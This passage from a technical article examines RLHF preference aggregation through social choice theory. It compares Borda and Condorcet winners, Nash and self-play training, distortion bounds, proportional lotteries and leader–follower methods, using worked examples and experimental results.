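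Both papers assume the Bradley–Terry model, as do Verma and colleagues and Liu and colleagues. Under that model, the Condorcet and Borda winners are the same, so none of these methods has to choose between them. No reward function fits the four-response example, so the methods' guarantees do not apply there, and the choice of pairs would influence which response wins, as it does in best-of-n.

### Consensus and majority

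The argument for choosing the Borda winner is that one model has to serve many people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda winner as a broadly acceptable compromise, whereas a majority's favourite may have strong opponents. Response B was such a compromise in the divided population that could have produced the four-response matrix. The survey also gives the classic criticism that such a rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

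Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, object that Borda can override a clear majority. In their example, five people rank three colours. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue is the first choice of three people out of five, but red wins more of the individual comparisons:

| Colour | Comparisons won | First choices |
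|---|---|---|
| Red | 7 | 2 |
| Blue | 6 | 3 |
| Green | 2 | 0 |

Red's Borda lead over blue depends on green, which everyone likes less than red. Without green, blue wins by three to two. By the same calculation as for C and D, online training targets red only while green makes up more than 20 percent of the samples. A defender of Borda could answer that nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. This is a weak argument for red, because three people rank red last once the model stops producing green.

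Averaging votes also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. The majority prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20 percent of users who need it and −1 point to the others. Its average value is then 1.2 points, but it loses 80 percent of comparisons. Choosing the Condorcet winner instead of the Borda winner would not help, since the two are the same when there are only two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

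Labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the divided population above, suppose just over 30 percent of people, who all favour A and honestly rank B second, claim to rank B last. B's Borda score falls below 0.55, and A wins. These people would have no reason to misreport under the Condorcet rule, because A is already the Condorcet winner. But under any reasonable deterministic voting rule, there are some populations in which people can gain by misreporting.

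Real reward models may not even follow the Borda score, because they cannot set each response's reward independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit with such a reward can reverse a unanimous preference, which Borda never does. Changing a weight affects many comparisons at once, so the best overall fit may get the unanimous pair wrong.

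More detailed features help with this problem but not with cycles. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) separates a reward model's excess loss into the part due to information lost by treating different responses as the same and the part due to conflicts that no single score can resolve. Finer distinctions reduce the first part but can expose more conflicts. On three datasets of real preferences, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A more detailed model could in principle reproduce a simpler one's rewards, so any increase in the total must come from imperfect fitting of the reward.

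When three responses beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, the best-fitting rewards are equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that random variation in training would then probably give one response a slightly higher reward. Further optimization would push the model towards it, even though nothing in the preferences favours it.

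## Online training as a game between policies

A reward model gives each response its own score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. Training can avoid these scores by treating the choice of model as a game in which two language models answer the same prompt and the preferred answer wins. The solution of this game is a von Neumann winner.

### The objective

Wang and colleagues first studied preference learning as a game between two policies in 2023, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to language models. Their objective is

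max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where P(π beats π′) is the chance that a response from policy π beats a response from policy π′ to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. For a single prompt, this is the definition of a von Neumann winner, or maximal lottery, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that training on the objective reproduces it.

The method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and returns the probability that the first wins. Munos and colleagues argue that this makes the result much less sensitive to the mix of responses in the training data, because the model learns each pair's probability separately. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives an extreme case. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the data contain no comparisons of A with C. A fitted reward then ranks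 A first, and leaving out a different pair would put B or C first. A preference model doesn't have to rank the responses, but it still has to estimate the missing pair's probability without direct data.

An example from Munos and colleagues shows how training on a reward model and finding an equilibrium differ when a population is almost evenly split. Three groups of people judge three responses, and each group cares about only one pair. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the groups make up 31.3, 34.3 and 34.3 percent of the population, a reward model scores response 1 slightly above the others, and a policy trained on it with a negligible penalty returns response 1 every time. If the first group were slightly larger than the other two, the policy would return response 2 every time. The equilibrium returns responses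 1 and 2 with probability 34.3 percent each and response 3 with probability 31.3 percent, and these probabilities change smoothly with the sizes of the groups. This stability depends on the cycle in the preferences; in the example with English and Spanish speakers, a two-point change in the population moved almost half of the lottery's weight.

### Self-play with one model

Sparring finds the equilibrium with two learners, which for language models would mean training two large networks against each other. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one is enough. The game is symmetric, so two copies that start out the same and follow the same rule stay the same. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), repeats four steps:

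1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current model.
2. Compare every pair.
3. Give each response a reward equal to the share of the other samples it beats.
4. Update the model by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The reward in step 3 is a Borda score with the current model as the opponent. The method therefore differs from training on a fixed reward only in that the opponents change as the model changes.

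One of the simplest updates is multiplicative weights, which multiplies each response's probability by e^(η × win rate) and rescales. With η = 5, this update moved the model from B to A in the four-response example. The table applies it to the three-response cycle, in which A beats B with probability 0.90, B beats C with probability 0.60 and C beats A with probability 0.60.

| Updates completed | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
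|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 58.9% | 7.4% | 33.7% | 49.6% | 29.8% | 55.2% |
| 3 | 55.5% | 2.6% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 32.0% | 55.3% |
| 4 | 46.0% | 1.0% | 53.0% | 45.1% | 36.9% | 54.5% |

A gains at first because it beats B easily. After two updates B is rare, so A wins less than half its duels and C starts to take over. Once C dominates, B recovers, and then A does. The current model keeps cycling, and only the average over training approaches the von Neumann winner.

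The argument is the same as for sparring, but with one regret term instead of two. If the algorithm's regret per round is r, no response beats the average of the models trained so far more than 1/2 + r of the time. For multiplicative weights with a well-chosen η, r is at most √(ln K / (2T)), where K is the number of responses and T is the number of rounds. With three responses and η near 0.04, this bound requires about 5,500 rounds to guarantee that no response beats the average more than 51 percent of the time.

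Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on continuous-control tasks, not on language models. When a single reward explained the preferences, SPO needed fewer samples than methods that train a reward model. When the preferences formed a cycle, the reward-based method always converged to one option, while SPO found the mixture.

### What the penalty does to the equilibrium

In practice, each player also pays a penalty of τ times its KL divergence from the base policy. Munos and colleagues prove that this modified game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

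π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(win rate of y against π / τ)

This is the formula for IPO, except that the opponent is the equilibrium policy itself. For the three-response cycle and a base policy that gives each response equally often, the solutions are:

| Penalty τ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Strongest response's win rate against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 60.0% (A) |
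| 0.5 | 38.9% | 26.5% | 34.6% | 57.1% (A) |
| 0.164 | 41.7% | 16.7% | 41.7% | 52.5% (A and C) |
| 0.05 | 30.4% | 11.2% | 58.4% | 51.9% (C) |
| 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% (all) |

A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy, so the responses that beat the base policy most often gain the most. The game then favours the Borda winner, A. A strong penalty also kept the Borda winner ahead in the four-response example, so a developer who chooses a game to get Condorcet winners has to keep the penalty weak.

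### Later methods

Keeping every past version of a large model to average them takes a lot of storage, and much of the later work tries to make the latest version good enough to use alone. Nash-MD, by Munos and colleagues, trains against a geometric mixture of the current and initial policies. They prove for an idealized version that the latest policy converges to the penalized equilibrium. Nash-EMA instead uses a running average of past network weights as the opponent.

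Other methods mainly change how the network learns from comparisons. SPPO, which has the same full name as SPO, estimates each sample's win rate and uses least squares to fit the change in log-probability that multiplicative weights would make. Direct Nash Optimization trains on pairs of responses with clearly different win rates, using a loss like DPO's. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization also learns from pairs but does not need to estimate each response's win rate.

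Optimistic methods use the current round as a prediction of the next, while extragradient methods take a trial step and use the result to correct the real one. Both dampen the circling. Pásztor and colleagues single out EGPO, an extragradient method, for its strong guarantees about the latest policy. Optimism also makes the average policy converge faster. Nash Mirror Descent, the optimistic method for best-of-n, needed 882 rounds to guarantee a 51 percent limit for 64 responses, whereas the bound for plain multiplicative weights is about 20,800 rounds.

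### One response or several

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie and there is no penalty, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only equilibrium, because it is the only von Neumann winner, as proved earlier. Conversely, a response that is an equilibrium by itself must win at least half its duels against every rival. Without ties, it must win more than half, which makes it the Condorcet winner. An equilibrium that mixes responses must include at least three, because if there were only two, the one that beats the other would also beat the mixture.

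Liu and colleagues see this as a way to preserve minority preferences, because under their random-ranking model a large pool almost never has a Condorcet winner. But most of the pools that Hosseini and colleagues checked had a Condorcet winner. In those pools, an unpenalized equilibrium collapses to one response, as reward-based training does.

The payoff in the game need not be the win probability. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, let it be any function Ψ of that probability and ask which functions keep the good properties. For continuous functions and no ties, the conditions are:

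| Property | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Returns the Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) is below Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2, and at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above it |
| Also mixes responses if there is none | Ψ(t) is below Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) |
| Returns only members of the Smith set | Ψ(t) is below Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) |

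The equilibrium is sure to stay inside the Smith set, or top cycle, only if a loss lowers the payoff by exactly as much as the corresponding win raises it. Both the win probability and the log-odds meet this condition. In the three-response cycle, the log-odds game gives A and B 13.5 percent each and C 73 percent, compared with 16.7, 16.7 and 66.7 percent for the usual game. The choice between these payoffs changes the mixture but not which responses are eligible. Shi and colleagues conclude that an imperfect preference model still leads to the Condorcet winner if it gets the direction of every majority right. This is hard to achieve when the winner's margins are as small as A's in the four-response example.

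They also prove that no smooth payoff that a model could learn from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to a chosen target policy, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds. A developer therefore can't make the model's answers match the population's preferences in some exact proportion by adjusting the payoff.

The equilibrium probabilities can also be counterintuitive. If everyone came to prefer A to B in the three-response cycle, A's probability of beating B would rise from 0.90 to 1, but its share of the lottery would fall from 16.7 to 14.3 percent, because C's weight increases with A's margin over B.

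Near-copies can also disturb the lottery, although exact copies cannot, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes. If A beats B by a tiny margin, A gets all the weight. Adding a near-copy of A that loses to B and beats A by the same margin creates a cycle with equal margins, and B's share rises from zero to one third, however small the margin is.

### Does Borda serve average utility better?

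One argument for Borda is that a compromise leaves people better off on average than a narrow majority's favourite. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) tests this by bounding each method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. It uses the same logistic model of noisy choices as Alipour and Goyal, with values between 0 and 1 and less noise for a larger β.

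Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Take β = 5 and suppose that 20 percent of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Every duel is then almost exactly even, so the comparisons do not reveal that a is special. But its average utility is about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

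(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many responses. At β = 5 this is about 2.5.

The equilibrium achieves this bound. The proof brackets the logistic curve between straight lines, which shows that the chance of x beating y exceeds one half by at most

β · (L · utility of x − ℓ · utility of y)

where L = 1/4 is the curve's slope at zero and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. The equilibrium wins at least half its duels against any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Substituting the two policies for x and y, L times the equilibrium's utility must be at least ℓ times the best policy's. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower bound. The argument still works if the policies have to stay within a fixed KL divergence of the base policy, because the equilibrium then competes with the best policy within the same limit.

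Reward-based training has no such protection. Without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues bound Borda's distortion by the square of the equilibrium's, or about 6.4 at β = 5. The later bound from Alipour and Goyal is about 5.1. With a limit, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially in β. The following numbers, again for β = 5, illustrate their construction:

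| Share of people | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Response b beats c 3.6 percent of the time, and a beats c 3.2 percent of the time. If c makes up 99 percent of the responses in the training data, these duels determine the rewards, and b's is higher than a's. Yet a beats b 71 percent of the time and has an average utility of 0.194, compared with 0.03 for b. If the base policy hardly ever produces c and the KL limit prevents this from changing, the only real options are a and b, and training leads to b. The best policy would have about 6.5 times the average utility. In a similar example with β = 10 and even more lopsided data, the ratio is about 500.

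This failure requires training data that are very different from the base policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the data match those responses, a case closer to online training.

Despite the worst-case results, the equilibrium gives lower average utility than the Borda winner in some populations. Suppose 55 percent of people value A at 1, the rest value it at 0, and everyone values B at 0.9 and each of two other responses at 0.1. If people's choices have little noise, A is both the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium, and B is the Borda winner. A's average utility is 0.55 and B's is 0.9. When choices are very noisy, win probabilities are almost proportional to differences in value, and both methods pick the response with the highest average utility. Borda therefore serves average welfare better in some populations, but it isn't guaranteed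 to do so in general.

### Minorities and lotteries

If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another, both reward-based training and the game return the majority's answer every time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this ignores almost half the population and that a tiny shift in opinion would reverse the result.

A cycle doesn't guarantee proportional treatment either. Suppose 40 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. By a formula that Pásztor and colleagues give, the equilibrium returns A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent, so the smallest group gets its favourite more often than the middle group does.

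Pairwise comparisons do not contain enough information to implement the obvious proportional rule, which returns each response as often as people rank it first. If half the population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every duel is even. Every duel is also even if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but the first choices are then split between B and C instead of A and C.

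Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares the comparisons allow. For example, people who rank a response first prefer it to every rival, so their share cannot exceed its lowest win rate. In the four-response example, the shares can be at most 55 percent for A, 45 percent for B, and 10 percent each for C and D. Their policy chooses each group's favourite with a probability of at least a certain fraction of the group's share, and an adjustable setting moves the policy towards the Condorcet winner.

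Proportionality leaves the average user worse off in any one conversation. If 55 percent of people prefer one answer and 45 percent the other, always returning the majority's answer pleases 55 percent of users. A 55–45 lottery pleases 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5 percent, because it often gives people the other group's favourite. However, the lottery spreads disappointment more evenly over many conversations.

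A system that knows something about its users can do better than a single lottery for everyone. If half the users value only one answer and the other half value only another, any fixed lottery between the two gives an average utility of 0.5, whereas giving each group its own answer gives 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that uses group membership. For every group in a predefined list, even if the groups overlap, this policy asymptotically achieves the same distortion bound that the equilibrium achieves for the whole population.

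They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. In the group with the highest distortion, the best fixed lottery gave on average 1.08 times the utility of their policy and 1.28 times that of the ordinary equilibrium. The method requires knowing who belongs to which group, and small groups need more data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* also warns that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce views they already hold.

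### A leader and a follower

Randomness is a drawback when users need consistent answers. Pásztor and colleagues avoid it by having the players move in turn, as in a Stackelberg game. A leader gives a response, and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The leader tries to win as often as possible against the follower's reply.

Without a penalty, the leader gains nothing by randomizing. It returns the response with the highest win rate in its worst duel, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the three-response cycle, A and C each win their worst duel 40 percent of the time and B only 10 percent, so the leader can return either A or C. The follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A.

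The follower is meant for users who ask for another answer. If three equal groups of users have the cyclic rankings of the Condorcet paradox, the equilibrium lottery returns a given user's favourite within two draws 56 percent of the time and within three draws 70 percent of the time. The leader and follower return it within two steps 67 percent of the time and always within three. Any system that avoided repeating an answer would do equally well in this example, so the practical benefit depends on how much the follower improves real text.

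In the main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on prompts from HelpSteer2. They compared their method with RLOO, which trains on rewards, and with Nash-MD. The table shows how often a preference model preferred the response in each row.

| | Against the starting model | Against RLOO | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59.3% | – | 39.3% |
| Nash-MD | 72.1% | 60.7% | – |
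| Leader | 73.4% | 61.3% | 50.3% |
| Follower | 80.0% | 65.6% | 59.4% |

Nash-MD's lead over RLOO is direct evidence for game-based training, but the judge was apparently the preference model that supplied the game's training signal, so the comparison could favour methods trained against it. The leader does no better than Nash-MD. The follower outperforms both but requires generating a second response. The follower's training matters, because when Nash-MD was given the same instruction to improve its own answer, the preference model favoured the new version only 49.3 percent of the time.

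A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, with and without a correction for length, and scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
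| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

Pásztor and colleagues conclude that their method achieves substantially higher win rates than DPO. Its win rates are higher only after correcting for length, and the leader's advantage is then under two points. Without the correction, DPO outperforms both the leader and the follower. DPO also learned from other models' responses and feedback, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the game.

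All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. In the earlier tests on HelpSteer2, selecting among 64 samples also beat a small model trained towards an equilibrium by about ten points. A convincing test would train a current model twice on the same judge's comparisons, once with a reward and once with a game, and have a different judge compare the results.
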